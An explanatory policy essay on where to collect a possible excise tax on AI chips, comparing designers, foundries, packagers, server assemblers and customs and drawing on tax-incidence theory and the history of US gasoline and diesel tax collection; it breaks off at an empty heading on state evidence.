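# Where to collect an excise tax on AI chips: designers, foundries, packagers, server assemblers or customs

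## What would a tax on AI chips be, and whose hands does a chip pass through?

An excise on AI chips would be a tax on the specialised processors that data centres use to train and run artificial intelligence, due when a firm makes, sells, moves or imports one. Unlike a general sales tax, an excise applies to one kind of good, such as petrol, cigarettes or spirits. It normally covers domestic production as well as imports, whereas a tariff applies only to imports. No country appears to have enacted a general excise on AI chips. US lawmakers proposed taxes on AI throughout much of 2026, but these were mostly on things other than the chips themselves, such as data centres' electricity use and revenue.

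Any such tax needs a remitter, the firm that must report the tax and send the money to the government. The remitter may bear little of the cost. In an American shop, the customer pays the sales tax and the shopkeeper sends it to the state. A chip tax could work similarly. If a chip designer must send in $1,000 for every chip it sells, and it responds by raising its price by $800, the designer bears $200 of the tax per chip and its customers bear the rest. Economists call this final division of the cost the incidence of the tax.

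The law must also define a taxable event, the act that makes the tax due, such as the sale of a chip, its removal from a factory or its entry through customs. The collection point is the stage of the supply chain at which that event happens. It determines which firms have to register, keep records and undergo audits.

The tax can be ad valorem, which is a percentage of the price, or specific, which is a fixed sum per unit. A 5% ad valorem tax on a $20,000 chip yields $1,000, but only $500 if the price halves. A specific tax of $1,000 per chip doesn't change with the price. An auditor needs a believable price to check an ad valorem tax, and a reliable count and a clear definition of the unit to check a specific tax.

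The taxable good would be the AI accelerator, a chip built for the large parallel calculations of AI and sold as a packaged module with its memory. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which first found a mass market in video games. Nvidia, the leading seller, uses a single underlying architecture for its data-centre, gaming and other markets, according to its annual report for fiscal 2026, so a product's label is a weak guide to what it can do. US export controls instead use technical measures, such as a chip's total processing performance, its "performance density" and the speed at which it exchanges data with memory and with other chips. Even so, they caught a gaming card, the RTX 4090, which Nvidia lists among the products that exceeded the October 2023 thresholds.

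### From design to data centre

Nvidia is a fabless chip designer, meaning it hires other companies to make the chips it designs and sells. According to its annual report, it contracts out every phase of manufacture, from wafer fabrication to assembly, testing and packaging. A tax authority tracking one Nvidia accelerator would therefore have to follow it through several firms, usually in several countries.

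Engineers first produce a set of files that describe the chip's circuits. No physical goods exist at this stage. About 31,000 of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work in research and development. The company is headquartered in Santa Clara, California, but its staff are spread over 38 countries.

A foundry is a factory that makes chips from other companies' design files. It builds the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin silicon disc that carries many copies of the same design, each called a die. Nvidia uses foundries such as TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. Some dies on a finished wafer do not work, and even a working die cannot yet run an AI model because it lacks the memory and connections it needs.

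An accelerator relies on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Nvidia buys memory from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. Nvidia's suppliers procure most raw materials, but Nvidia may buy memory, substrates and various components directly.

In advanced packaging, the packager mounts working dies next to the memory stacks on a layer of very fine wiring, then fixes the whole to a base called a substrate. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", and Nvidia uses that technology. TSMC also makes wafers, so one company can do both steps. The accelerator is first complete when it leaves the packaging line. Nvidia also uses the word "packaging" for work that contract manufacturers do on its final products, so a statute that taxed "packagers" without defining them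 might cover both groups.

Contract manufacturers then mount the accelerator on a board, with its power supply and connectors, and test it. Nvidia names Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble and test its final products. Next, a server assembler adds central processors, networking equipment and cooling. One Blackwell system, from the generation of chips that Nvidia launched in 2024, links 72 GPUs and 36 central processors in a single liquid-cooled installation. To levy a specific tax at this stage, an inspector would have to count the accelerators inside a finished machine.

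Nvidia sells its data-centre products as modules, subsystems or complete racks. Its direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors, which build the modules into their own machines or resell them.

The supply chain crosses several borders. Korean memory may travel to Taiwan for packaging, the finished module to Mexico for assembly into a server, and the server to a data centre in Texas. Nvidia says its supply chain is mainly in Asia and is expanding into the United States and Latin America. Each import has an importer of record, who is legally responsible for the customs declaration and any duty due. Since January 2026, the United States has charged a 25% duty on a narrow range of advanced chips but exempted imports for use in US data centres, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*.

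Along the way, the firm that holds the goods often does not own them. Nvidia names its contractors in its account of its manufacturing but does not specify when title passes from one firm to the next, which private contracts determine. For a fabless designer, one would ordinarily expect the following arrangement.

| Step | Usual owner | Holder | Invoice | Typical location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Designer owns the design; no goods exist | Designer | None for a chip | United States, with staff elsewhere |
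| Wafer | Foundry, then designer on delivery | Foundry | Foundry bills designer for wafers | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| Memory | Memory maker, then its buyer | Memory maker, then packager | Memory maker bills designer or another supplier | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan |
| Advanced packaging | Designer | Packager | Packager bills designer for its work and materials | Mainly Taiwan |
| Module and board | Designer | Contract manufacturer | Manufacturer bills designer for assembly and any parts it bought | Mainly Asia |
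| Server or rack | Server maker if it has bought the modules; otherwise designer | Server assembler | Designer bills server maker for modules, and server maker bills its customer; or designer bills the customer for a whole system | Taiwan, Mexico, United States |
| Border crossing | Seller or buyer, depending on delivery terms | Carrier | Commercial invoice for the shipment, which need not reflect a new sale | Country of import |
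| Data centre | Operator, or a company that leases equipment to it | Operator | Operator bills its users for computing | Country of use |

Real transactions depart from this pattern in ways that matter for tax, including the timing of payment. Nvidia sometimes places non-cancellable orders ahead of its usual lead times, pays premiums, or puts down deposits to secure supply and capacity. Suppliers can then receive money well before any wafer exists, so a tax triggered by payment would fall due at a different time from one triggered by delivery.

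A company can also occupy more than one row. A manufacturer such as Hon Hai may assemble Nvidia-owned boards in one building and, in another, build servers around modules it has bought outright. The machinery and workers may be much the same in both buildings, but the manufacturer owns the chips only in the second.

Some cloud companies design their own chips. Nvidia counts Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft among its competitors because they have internal teams designing such hardware. If one of these companies commissions an accelerator and installs it in its own data centre, its contractors still bill it, but the finished accelerator may never be sold. There would then be no market price on which to charge an ad valorem tax.

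### Proposals in late 2026

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, gives the fullest list of taxes that local, state and federal governments could adopt. Two of the 34, a computer equipment tax and an AI chip tariff or export fee, concern chips. Ramzanali names data centre operators and the importers and exporters of chips as the payers. A designer that shipped its own chips abroad could owe the fee as an exporter, but it would owe nothing on chips it sold at home.

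American states have often exempted computer equipment from tax. In 2026, Virginia kept its sales and use tax exemption for certain data centre equipment but imposed the country's first excise on the electricity that data centres consume, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026).

Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, an August 2026 survey of federal proposals, describes no tax on chips. Representative Andrea Salinas's bill would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. Representative Greg Casar's would tax tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, at a rate linked to unemployment. Both would tax use and so recur for as long as the machines run, whereas a chip excise would normally be charged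 once, on the chip itself.

Senator Ron Wyden's plan comes closer to taxing the hardware. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would impose an excise tax on data centre operators' gross receipts at a low single-digit rate. It makes the operator liable even if another company owns the building, because ownership in this industry is complicated. For example, a large technology company may agree to lease all of a data centre's servers before the centre is built.

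They also cover operators that use their own machines and so have no receipts to tax. For the largest operators and customers, the government would estimate minimum receipts from part of the cost of the assets, annual expenses such as wages and electricity, and a profit markup. The tax would apply to the estimate or to actual receipts, whichever was greater. A chip excise would need a similar rule for accelerators that a company designs for its own use. Tax lawyers call a price set by legal rule, where no independent sale exists, a constructive price.

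Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax the ownership of companies, not the making or selling of chips, so it creates no collection point in the supply chain. The bill would impose what it calls an excise on "systemically important AI activity". The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* puts the amount at 50% of a qualifying company's outstanding equity, and companies would pay in shares. According to WinBuzzer's *Bernie Sanders Proposes $7 Trillion AI Wealth Fund Bill* (2026), the plan covers businesses with more than $200 million in annual AI sales and extends to "AI computing infrastructure", which could include a chip designer such as Nvidia.

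The closest thing to a chip designer paying by the sale is a 2025 deal in which Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of AI chips to China. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, called this in effect an export tax and said it appears to be unconstitutional. Nvidia, however, reports only that officials "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% or more of revenue from licensed sales, and that the government published no regulation to codify the requirement. Nvidia sold only about $60 million of its H20 chips under the licences of August 2025. The deal is a useful precedent for who might pay, but it offers little evidence on how a designer would report and remit a general excise year after year.

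Commentators have given more thought to whether governments should tax AI hardware than to who would remit the tax. O'Neil (2025), in *Taxing AI to serve public good*, favours taxing inputs to AI (energy, chips or computing time) and cites the 15% arrangement as an example of how such a tax could work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, oppose taxes on computing resources or AI hardware for now, comparing them to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would rather tax AI services when consumers buy them and leave business purchases untaxed. Their objection applies to a chip excise wherever the government collects it.

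No known bill or policy paper would require a chip designer, foundry or advanced packager to remit a general tax on AI chips.

### Five possible collection points

The supply chain offers five candidates:

- The designer could owe the tax when it sells an accelerator or puts one to use in its own data centre.
- The foundry could owe it when finished wafers leave the factory, before anyone has cut them into dies.
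- The advanced packager could owe it when a complete accelerator, with its memory attached, leaves the packaging line.
- The server assembler could owe it on each accelerator inside a server or rack that it ships.
- At customs, the importer of record could owe it when accelerators enter the taxing country, whether they arrive loose or already installed in servers.

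## Does it matter which firm sends the tax to the government?

In the textbook model, buyers and sellers share the cost of a tax in the same proportions whichever of them sends the money to the government. Suppose, for example, that data centres buy 500,000 AI chips a year at $20,000 each. For every $1,000 the price rises, buyers want 10,000 fewer chips and sellers offer 40,000 more. The government then introduces a tax of $1,000 per chip.

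If sellers remit the tax, they can add only part of it to their price. At $21,000, sellers would still keep $20,000 per chip and offer 500,000 chips, but buyers would want only 490,000. The market balances at $20,800. Buyers then pay $800 more than before and sellers keep $19,800, which is $200 less, so buyers want and sellers offer 8,000 fewer chips.

If buyers remit the tax, the invoice price falls to $19,800. Buyers also send the government $1,000 per chip, so each chip still costs them $20,800. Sales are again 492,000 chips, and the government again receives $492 million.

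How buyers and sellers split the tax depends on how strongly each side reacts to the price. If sellers offer *s* more chips for each extra $1,000, and buyers want *d* fewer, buyers bear *s*/(*s* + *d*) of the tax. Here that is 40,000/50,000, or 80%, whichever firm remits the tax. Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues (2013) note in *Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?* that who remits also makes no difference when sellers have market power, which matters in a trade that Nvidia leads. A dominant seller might pass on more or less than 80%, but the share would still not depend on who remitted.

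The result holds only after prices have had time to adjust. If a designer had already agreed to deliver 10,000 accelerators at $20,000 each when the tax began, and the contract did not mention new taxes, the firm named in the law would bear the $10 million tax on that order. A statute would therefore need a rule for contracts already in force.

### Where the result breaks down

In *Does It Matter Who Writes the Check to the Government?*, Slemrod (2008) argues that the irrelevance result applies to no real tax system, because all of them face avoidance and evasion. The cost of running a tax can depend on who remits it. Opportunities to evade also change how much firms want to buy or sell, which changes the price.

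Suppose the firms that remit a $1,000 tax on each chip can hide a tenth of their sales from the tax office. The tax then costs them about $900 per chip on average, and competition keeps them from raising their prices by more than that. In Kopczuk and colleagues' simplest model, with identical firms and free entry to the market, the buyer's price rises by exactly the share of the tax that remitters do not evade. If the government moved the obligation to firms that could hide nothing, both its revenue and the buyer's price would rise. Kopczuk and colleagues found this pattern in American diesel taxes, where retail prices depended on who remitted the tax.

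Large firms with audited accounts usually find it hard to hide sales, but they may know less about where their goods end up. For example, a foundry could hardly hide a million wafers, but it could accept a customer's false statement that the chips on them were for an untaxed use.

The number of firms that send in the tax matters because part of the cost of taxing a firm does not depend on its size. An inspector has to learn how each firm keeps its books, and a firm with ten times the sales does not take ten times as long to audit. In *Tax policy and the missing middle*, Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson (2011) model this fixed cost and find that the government may do best to exempt small firms. For example, if an audit costs $200,000 a year, the government loses $50,000 a year by taxing a firm that sells 150 chips a year and owes $1,000 on each.

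Exempting small firms gives firms just above the threshold a reason to shrink. Suppose the tax covered all the sales of any firm that sold at least 1,000 chips. A firm selling 1,100 would owe $1.1 million, but would owe nothing if it cut its sales to 999. In the model, such firms do shrink, leaving a gap in size between small firms and large ones. Dharmapala and colleagues cite evidence from Japan, where firms clustered just below 500 million yen in sales, the level at which they would lose preferential treatment under the 1989 value-added tax. Their model does not let firms split in two to stay under the threshold, which a real chip buyer could try.

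Most tax systems already collect much of their revenue from a few large payers. According to a 2007 report that Dharmapala and colleagues cite, 0.1% of business taxpayers in Argentina remitted 49% of revenue, and 0.4% in Kenya remitted 61%. A chip tax on a handful of designers would need no exemption to keep the number of remitters down, though a tax on thousands of data centre operators probably would.

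The textbook result applies to the two sides of a single sale. A government that moves the tax to a different stage of the supply chain may also change what it taxes. Suppose, again with invented prices, that a foundry charges $300 for the one die in each accelerator, the designer sells the accelerator for $20,000, and a server maker sells a server with eight accelerators for $250,000. To raise $1,000 per accelerator, the government would need a rate of 333% on the die, 5% on the accelerator or 3.2% on the server.

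These rates would encourage different kinds of avoidance. If a foundry and its customer shifted $30 from the invoice for a die to an untaxed service, they would save $100 in tax. Shifting $30 from the price of an accelerator would save $1.50. The server tax is less sensitive to a false price, but it also falls on the machine's cooling, ordinary processors and metal frame, so it favours buyers who purchase those parts separately.

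A specific tax avoids disputes about price, but the unit taxed still changes from stage to stage. A fixed sum per wafer would also fall on dies that turn out not to work. The stage also affects which chips are taxed. A tax on an American designer's sales would include chips bound for Europe unless the law exempted them, while a tax at American customs would exclude those chips but include imports from foreign designers.

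### The case for collecting a carbon tax upstream

The fullest argument for taxing a few firms near the start of a supply chain comes from work on carbon taxes. In *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, Metcalf and Weisbach (2009) calculated that the United States could cover 80% of its greenhouse gas emissions by collecting the tax at fewer than 3,000 points. They judged that adding sources such as cement works, steel mills and landfills could raise coverage to almost 90% at a modest extra cost.

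The contrast was sharpest for oil. The United States had 146 working refineries and 247 million registered vehicles, so a tax on refined fuel was far easier to collect than a tax on exhaust fumes. Metcalf and Weisbach looked for the point between extraction and use where the government could most easily tax nearly all of a fuel, which was not necessarily the earliest stage. The country had almost 450,000 natural gas wells, and they proposed collecting either from the 500 largest well operators, who produced more than 93% of the gas, or from the plants that process it.

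A tax on coal could be collected from 1,438 mines or 1,470 coal-fired generating units, so the number of payers hardly mattered. Metcalf and Weisbach preferred the mines because a tax there would also cover coal bought by factories, and because mines release methane that the government would want to tax anyway.

Their argument rests on two principles. The first is that a given amount of fuel releases the same carbon wherever and whenever someone burns it, so the government can tax the fuel instead of the emissions. The second is the textbook result that who sends the tax to the government does not affect who bears it or how people respond to it. Kopczuk and colleagues object to the second principle, saying that the carbon tax literature largely assumes that the collection point has no effect on prices.

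The physical principle applies poorly to chips. A barrel of oil's carbon content is fixed from the start, but a wafer's AI computing power is not. Some of its dies will fail, and others may go into gaming cards or into accelerators whose speed depends partly on memory that a packager adds later. The closer a chip is to completion, the better the taxable unit matches what the government wants to tax.

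Some crude oil becomes asphalt, which nobody burns, so a tax on all crude oil would need a system of credits. Taxing refineries instead would avoid much of the need for credits, because they could pay a separate tax on each product and none on asphalt. Metcalf and Weisbach would also exempt exchanges of stock between refineries, because otherwise the same fuel could be taxed twice. A chip tax would raise similar questions about exports, and about modules that pass between a designer, a distributor and a server maker before anyone uses them.

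A common argument for collecting the tax further downstream is that people respond more to a tax they can see. Metcalf and Weisbach doubted that visibility mattered much for electric utilities and industrial buyers of energy. It probably matters even less for a company ordering thousands of accelerators, because a buyer that large has a strong reason to study the full price.

They would extend a tax to more sources as long as the benefit of adding the next one exceeds the extra cost of administration and compliance. They had no data on those administrative costs and relied on judgement. They also noted that no carbon pricing scheme at the time collected upstream. The European Union's, for instance, covered large industrial plants and power stations. Their paper therefore offers a careful design for upstream collection but no record of its performance.

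### A way to compare the costs

The yearly cost of a collection point can be written as a sum:

**Total cost = (number of remitters × cost per remitter) + tax lost to evasion + tax lost on chips out of reach + cost of handling refunds**

The cost per remitter includes what the government spends on audits and what the firm spends on compliance. Chips are out of reach if they never pass through the stage where the tax is collected in a place where the state can enforce it. The last term is the cost of checking refund claims. It excludes refunds correctly paid on untaxed uses, which are not losses, and false claims, which count as evasion.

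The table applies this to a tax meant to raise $20 billion a year. It compares collection from 10 chip designers with collection from 2,000 data centre buyers. Every input is invented, and the percentages are shares of the $20 billion.

| Yearly cost | 10 designers | 2,000 data centre buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Remitters | 10 × $2 million = $20 million | 2,000 × $200,000 = $400 million |
| Evasion | 0.5% = $100 million | 3% = $600 million |
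| Chips out of reach | 6% = $1,200 million | 1% = $200 million |
| Handling refunds | $80 million | $20 million |
| Total | $1,400 million | $1,220 million |

Collecting from designers instead of buyers saves $380 million in remitter costs, only 1.9% of the tax. If the two options were otherwise equal, that advantage would disappear once collecting from designers missed 1.9 percentage points more of the chips than collecting from buyers did. In the full table, collecting from designers also means less evasion and more refunds, and it becomes the cheaper choice if the share of chips out of reach falls below 5.1%.

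The smaller the tax, the stronger the case for collecting it at the stage with the fewest payers rather than the stage that misses the fewest chips. The cost of remitting the tax is roughly the same whether the government collects $1 billion or $20 billion, because firms must keep much the same records. On a $1 billion tax, the same $380 million saving would offset a 38-percentage-point loss of coverage.

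A higher rate also gives buyers more reason to look for untaxed chips. If a foreign designer that the state can't tax sells a comparable accelerator, each added dollar of tax increases that designer's advantage. The 6% in the table might be accurate in the first year but too low by the fifth.

The table treats a dollar of lost tax as equal to a dollar spent on paperwork. That suits a finance ministry with a revenue target, but it overstates the loss to the whole country, because uncollected tax stays in somebody's hands while an auditor's working hours are used up. The country's loss is the harm from raising the missing money another way, plus the harm when untaxed sellers win business from more efficient taxed ones. If each dollar of lost tax counts as 30 cents, another invented figure, the designers' total falls to $490 million and the buyers' to $660 million, which makes designers the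 better choice despite their larger gap in coverage.

No published source appears to give real values for these terms in the chip trade. Six criteria can still help identify, from the available evidence, which terms are likely to be large at each stage.

| Criterion | What favours a collection point | Main cost affected |
|---|---|---|
| Number of remitters | Few firms, with good accounts | Cost of remitters |
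| Legal reach | The state can inspect the firm's records and collect from its assets, and few chips bypass the firm | Chips out of reach |
| Recognising the taxed chip | The firm knows whether the item is an AI accelerator | Evasion and refunds |
| Knowing the price | The firm takes part in a sale between independent companies | Evasion through false prices |
| Volume of refunds | Few chips go on to be exported or put to untaxed uses | Handling refunds |
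| Leakage afterwards | Few chips can enter the taxed market later without having borne the tax | Evasion |

A collection point with good legal reach can still have high leakage. For example, a state might have full authority over every designer within its borders and refund the tax on each chip they export. If a trader smuggled some of those chips back in, each would have a $1,000 advantage over a taxed chip.

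Recognition may be the hardest criterion to satisfy in law. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that any definition of taxable computing will be either so narrow that firms avoid the tax by relabeling their computing or so broad that it covers everything with a processor. His examples include a GPU that renders a video game and a phone that corrects spelling. A tax on physical accelerators avoids some of this problem because nobody has to measure what the chip does each hour. It still needs a technical definition that separates accelerators from other chips, and a firm that can tell whether a product meets it.

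### The objection to taxing an input

Some economists oppose a chip tax however it is administered, because businesses use accelerators to produce other things, and taxing such an input can push them towards wasteful methods of production. Suppose a company can do a job with $100 worth of computing or $103 worth of other resources. A 5% tax raises the cost of computing to $105, so the company switches to the $103 method. The job then uses $3 more in resources than necessary, and the government collects no tax on it.

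Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026), trace this objection to a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. Under its assumptions, a government should tax final consumption and avoid changing how goods are produced. Korinek and Lockwood therefore oppose hardware taxes for now, except as a second choice if something limits consumption taxes. They see a stronger case for such taxes in a hypothetical later economy where autonomous AI systems use much of their own output.

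The Diamond–Mirrlees objection is strongest against a chip tax whose only purpose is revenue. Korinek and Lockwood set aside taxes meant to correct harms from AI. They also discuss work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz suggesting that, where redistribution is costly, a tax on machines that replace workers could steer companies towards technology that helps workers. Dharmapala and colleagues point out that the Diamond–Mirrlees result also ignores administrative costs, which is why their model can justify an exemption that distorts production.

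Albrecht adds that drug developers, weather services and fraud detection companies all use computing, so they would all pay more and pass on some of the increase. *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, says the result is a hidden tax on final products that varies with the number of stages in their production.

Critics often use the word "cascading" for this, but it covers two different problems. In the first, a company marks up a cost that already includes the tax. If a cloud company and then a software company each add 20% to their costs, a $1,000 tax could raise the final bill by $1,440. In the second, the law taxes the same chip more than once, for example when the designer sells it and again when it crosses a border inside a server. Albrecht compares a computing tax to a 10% tariff on car parts, which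 he says becomes an effective tax of 30% on the finished car. A single charge couldn't raise the price that much if later firms only added their usual percentage markup, because even a car made entirely of imported parts would then cost only 10% more. Careful drafting can prevent a second charge on the same chip, but it can't keep the first charge out of the prices of products made with the chip.

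The distortion remains wherever the tax is collected. In the example at the start of this section, an accelerator costs the data centre $20,800 whether the seller or the buyer remits the tax. If a packager or an importer had to remit it instead, the data centre would have the same reason to buy fewer chips, provided the tax per chip and the coverage stayed the same. A government could exempt business buyers, or give them credits as a value-added tax does, but businesses buy nearly all AI accelerators, so little of the tax would be left.

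Making the designer remit the excise does not turn it into a tax on the designer's profits either. Korinek and Lockwood consider it efficient to tax the rents of companies that produce computing hardware, meaning profits above what they need to justify their investment. A dominant chip designer may well earn such rents. But an excise of $1,000 per chip would be due whether the chip sold at a loss or at a large profit, and the designer could pass on as much of it to its customers as if they remitted it themselves.

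## What happened when fuel taxes were collected further upstream?

In 1959 the US Congress moved the federal gasoline tax downstream, from refiners to wholesalers. Criminals learned to exploit the change, so Congress moved the tax back upstream in 1988 and made a similar change for diesel in 1994.

### How the federal tax works today

Gasoline usually travels from the refinery by pipeline or ship to a terminal, a group of storage tanks where trucks load fuel for petrol stations. It can make that journey untaxed if the firms involved have registered with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The tax is due at the terminal's rack, the equipment that pumps fuel into trucks and railcars. At the current rate of 18.4 cents a gallon, the tax on an 8,000-gallon truckload is $1,472.

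The position holder owes this tax. The IRS's *Excise Taxes* (2025) defines the position holder as the firm listed in the terminal operator's records as holding the fuel, normally under a contract to use the tanks. Suppose a refiner sells fuel to a trader, who sells it to a distributor, and the fuel stays in the same tank. If all three firms are registered, neither sale is taxable, and the distributor owes the tax when trucks load the fuel.

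If a firm sells untaxed fuel within this system to an unregistered buyer, the sale triggers the tax, which the seller normally owes. If a position holder is unregistered, the terminal operator is also liable. The operator avoids liability only if it is registered and holds a certificate of the position holder's status that it has no reason to doubt, so it has a strong incentive to check its customers. A firm that fails to register when required faces a penalty of $10,000, plus $1,000 for each further day. Imports by ship or pipeline can enter the untaxed system, while fuel that crosses the border by truck is taxable on entry.

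Every month, terminal operators report what each terminal received and delivered. The companies that operate the pipelines, ships and barges serving the terminals file their own reports. An auditor can therefore compare a position holder's tax return with records from firms that had no part in preparing it.

Some fuel is exempt, such as diesel for heating or construction machinery. This diesel can leave the terminal untaxed if it is dyed. Otherwise, the tax is due first and somebody has to claim it back. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the position holder sells 8,000 gallons of undyed diesel as heating oil after it leaves the terminal. The position holder still owes the tax because the fuel was not dyed at the rack. Some sellers can claim refunds on behalf of exempt customers, but they must first register with the IRS.

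Congress originally made terminal operators pay the tax on fuel leaving their tanks, under a law that took effect in 1988, according to the Treasury Department's *Report to the Congress on Evasion of the Federal Gasoline Excise Tax* (1987). But a terminal operator often stores fuel that belongs to other companies. In 1991 the IRS proposed to charge the position holder, the firm with the commercial interest in the fuel. This was one of three major issues in the public comments, and the IRS kept the rule after a hearing. The position holder now pays the tax, and the terminal operator still supplies the records.

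### How the daisy chain worked

Before 1959, refiners and importers remitted the tax when they sold gasoline to a wholesaler. The wholesaler had to reimburse them straight away but couldn't recover the money until it resold the fuel. A company that owned both a refinery and a distribution business owed no tax until it sold to a dealer. Congress reduced this advantage in 1959 by letting wholesale distributors register as "producers", who could buy untaxed fuel and pay the tax when they resold it. In 1984 Congress extended the same treatment to retail chains with ten or more stations.

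The change helped independent wholesalers' cash flow but multiplied the number of firms remitting the tax. In fiscal 1986 the IRS received 33,792 quarterly returns showing gasoline tax, which implies roughly 8,400 filers.

Registered wholesalers could sell untaxed fuel to each other. Criminals used this rule to build "daisy chains" of companies that resold the same fuel on paper. For example, company A might buy a million gallons from a refiner without tax and sell them to company B, which would sell them to company C. Company C would then sell them to an unregistered distributor at a price that supposedly included the tax. The fuel itself would go straight to the distributor. At the 1987 rate of 9.1 cents a gallon, company C would owe the government $91,000, but it would keep the money, or share it with the others, and disappear.

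Investigators called the firm in company C's position the "burn company", according to *Motor Fuel Tax Evasion* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Some companies in these chains were just post office boxes, with no assets and officers who lived abroad. Others did some legitimate business but also let criminals use their registration numbers.

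An auditor starting at the petrol station would find paperwork showing that the retailer had bought tax-paid fuel. To find the missing tax, the auditor had to trace the fuel's ownership back through every resale, long after motorists had burned it. The last company in the trail often had nothing left to seize. The IRS could not require wholesalers to post a bond (money or a guarantee that it could claim if they failed to pay).

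The fraud also put pressure on honest firms. A distributor that kept the tax could undercut its rivals by several cents a gallon, and the Treasury Department warned that a dealer might have to buy suspect fuel or go out of business. Tax increases had also recently raised the potential profit from fraud. A Congressional Research Service report republished in Tax Notes lists five fuel tax increases between 1983 and 1993, the first of which raised the rate from 4 to 9 cents a gallon in April 1983.

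Ordinary audits recovered only part of the loss. In fiscal 1986 the IRS examined 2,411 gasoline tax returns, about 7% of the total, and proposed $36 million in extra tax and penalties. The Treasury Department estimated the annual loss at $250 million, nearly 3% of the $9 billion the tax raised. It attributed about $100 million to organised fraud. Other losses came from firms that used the wrong rate, failed to file, or wrongly treated sales as exempt.

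### The gasoline reform of 1988

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 made gasoline taxable when it left the refinery or terminal, starting in January 1988. This reduced the number of remitters and tied the tax mainly to the fuel's physical movement. The tax had previously depended on a sale to an unregistered buyer, which a gang could hide in paperwork. Companies could still trade the fuel many times on paper while it sat in a tank, but it had to pass through the terminal's loading rack to reach a petrol station.

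The number of gasoline taxpayers fell from about 8,000 to 1,000, according to the Federal Highway Administration. The Treasury Department expected the change to raise an extra $300 million in fiscal 1988 and $200 million in each of the next four years, a total of $1.1 billion. That would have eliminated about 80% of the estimated loss. The forecast was optimistic because $200 million is twice the Treasury's estimate of organised fraud, so the reform would also have had to prevent many ordinary errors and omissions.

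The Treasury Department made this forecast before the reform took effect, and nobody seems to have established whether it was right. In 1992 the GAO tried to find out whether Congress and the IRS had curbed fuel tax evasion, but it didn't have enough data to tell. The case for the 1988 reform therefore rests on the fall in the number of taxpayers and on how daisy-chain evasion worked, not on a measured rise in revenue.

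Wholesalers soon sought an exception. In October 1987 the House of Representatives approved a bill that would have let registered dealers keep buying untaxed fuel if they posted a bond or offered other proof that they could pay. The Treasury Department opposed it. A bond helps the government collect a tax once an auditor has identified who owes it, but daisy chains succeeded largely by preventing auditors from identifying that firm. The exception would also have let more firms hold untaxed fuel, which would have given the IRS more firms to audit.

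Officials later considered moving collection further upstream, to the refinery. GAO had advised Congress to investigate the level of evasion and to move the collection point if it was high enough. In its follow-up, GAO reported that the FHWA's best estimate of gasoline tax evasion considerably exceeded what the move would have cost the industry. That estimate was based on officials' professional judgement, and Congress did not move the collection point for the gasoline tax.

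### Diesel and the red dye

The 1986 law did not move the diesel tax to the rack, and diesel fraud kept growing. Diesel was also harder to police than gasoline because much of it was legitimately exempt. A truck engine can run on home heating fuel. A distributor could buy 2,500 gallons tax-free for a farm, deliver 500 and sell the other 2,000 to a truck stop at the full taxed price. The terminal's records would show nothing wrong, because the fraud took place after the fuel had left.

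A 1993 law dealt with both problems by moving the diesel tax from the wholesaler to the terminal and requiring dye in any diesel that left the terminal for an untaxed use. An inspector could then check whether a driver was using untaxed fuel by taking a sample from the truck's tank, without examining invoices. According to 1995 meeting minutes published by the FHWA, Minnesota had taken 2,300 fuel samples under an agreement with the IRS and had made 53 assessments.

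Receipts rose sharply. GAO's *Diesel Fuel Excise Tax Change* (1996) reports that diesel tax collections grew by about $1.2 billion from 1993 to 1994, excluding revenue from a simultaneous rate increase of 4.3 cents a gallon. It cites estimates that better compliance accounted for $600 million to $700 million of this growth. The Treasury Department adjusted its estimate for economic growth and for an increase in refunds and credits, which matters because a government that taxes more fuel at the terminal must also refund more tax. The GAO puts total diesel tax collections in 1994 at about $6.7 billion, so the gain from compliance was around a tenth of the total.

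*Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation* (Marion and Muehlegger, 2008) compared sales of taxed diesel and untaxed heating oil before and after dyeing began in October 1993. If truckers had been burning untaxed fuel, the dye should have pushed them towards taxed diesel even if they drove no more. Sales of diesel rose by 26%, and sales of heating oil fell by a similar amount. The fall in heating oil sales is important evidence because an economic boom could explain the rise in diesel sales but would not normally reduce heating oil sales.

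The 26% increase in sales suggests more evasion than the official estimate does. If tax receipts had risen by the same percentage, the increase would have been worth about $1.4 billion at 1994 levels. That is twice the top of the official range for compliance, and closer to the full $1.2 billion increase in receipts. The comparison is rough, partly because refunds affect receipts and not sales. Still, the Treasury Department's adjustments may have been too cautious.

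Evasion had also reduced the revenue from earlier tax increases. In a working paper version of the study, Marion and Muehlegger estimated that a 10% increase in the tax rate raised revenue by about 6% before the dye programme. They calculated that without evasion it would have raised revenue by 8.5%, which is still less than 10% because people buy less fuel when it costs more.

Neither the receipts nor the study of the dye can show how much of the improvement came from moving the collection point, because the dye and the move to the terminal came within months of each other and each made the other more useful. Collecting at the terminal gave the government a few places to require the dye, and the dye stopped people from later using exempt fuel for taxable purposes.

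### Evidence from the states

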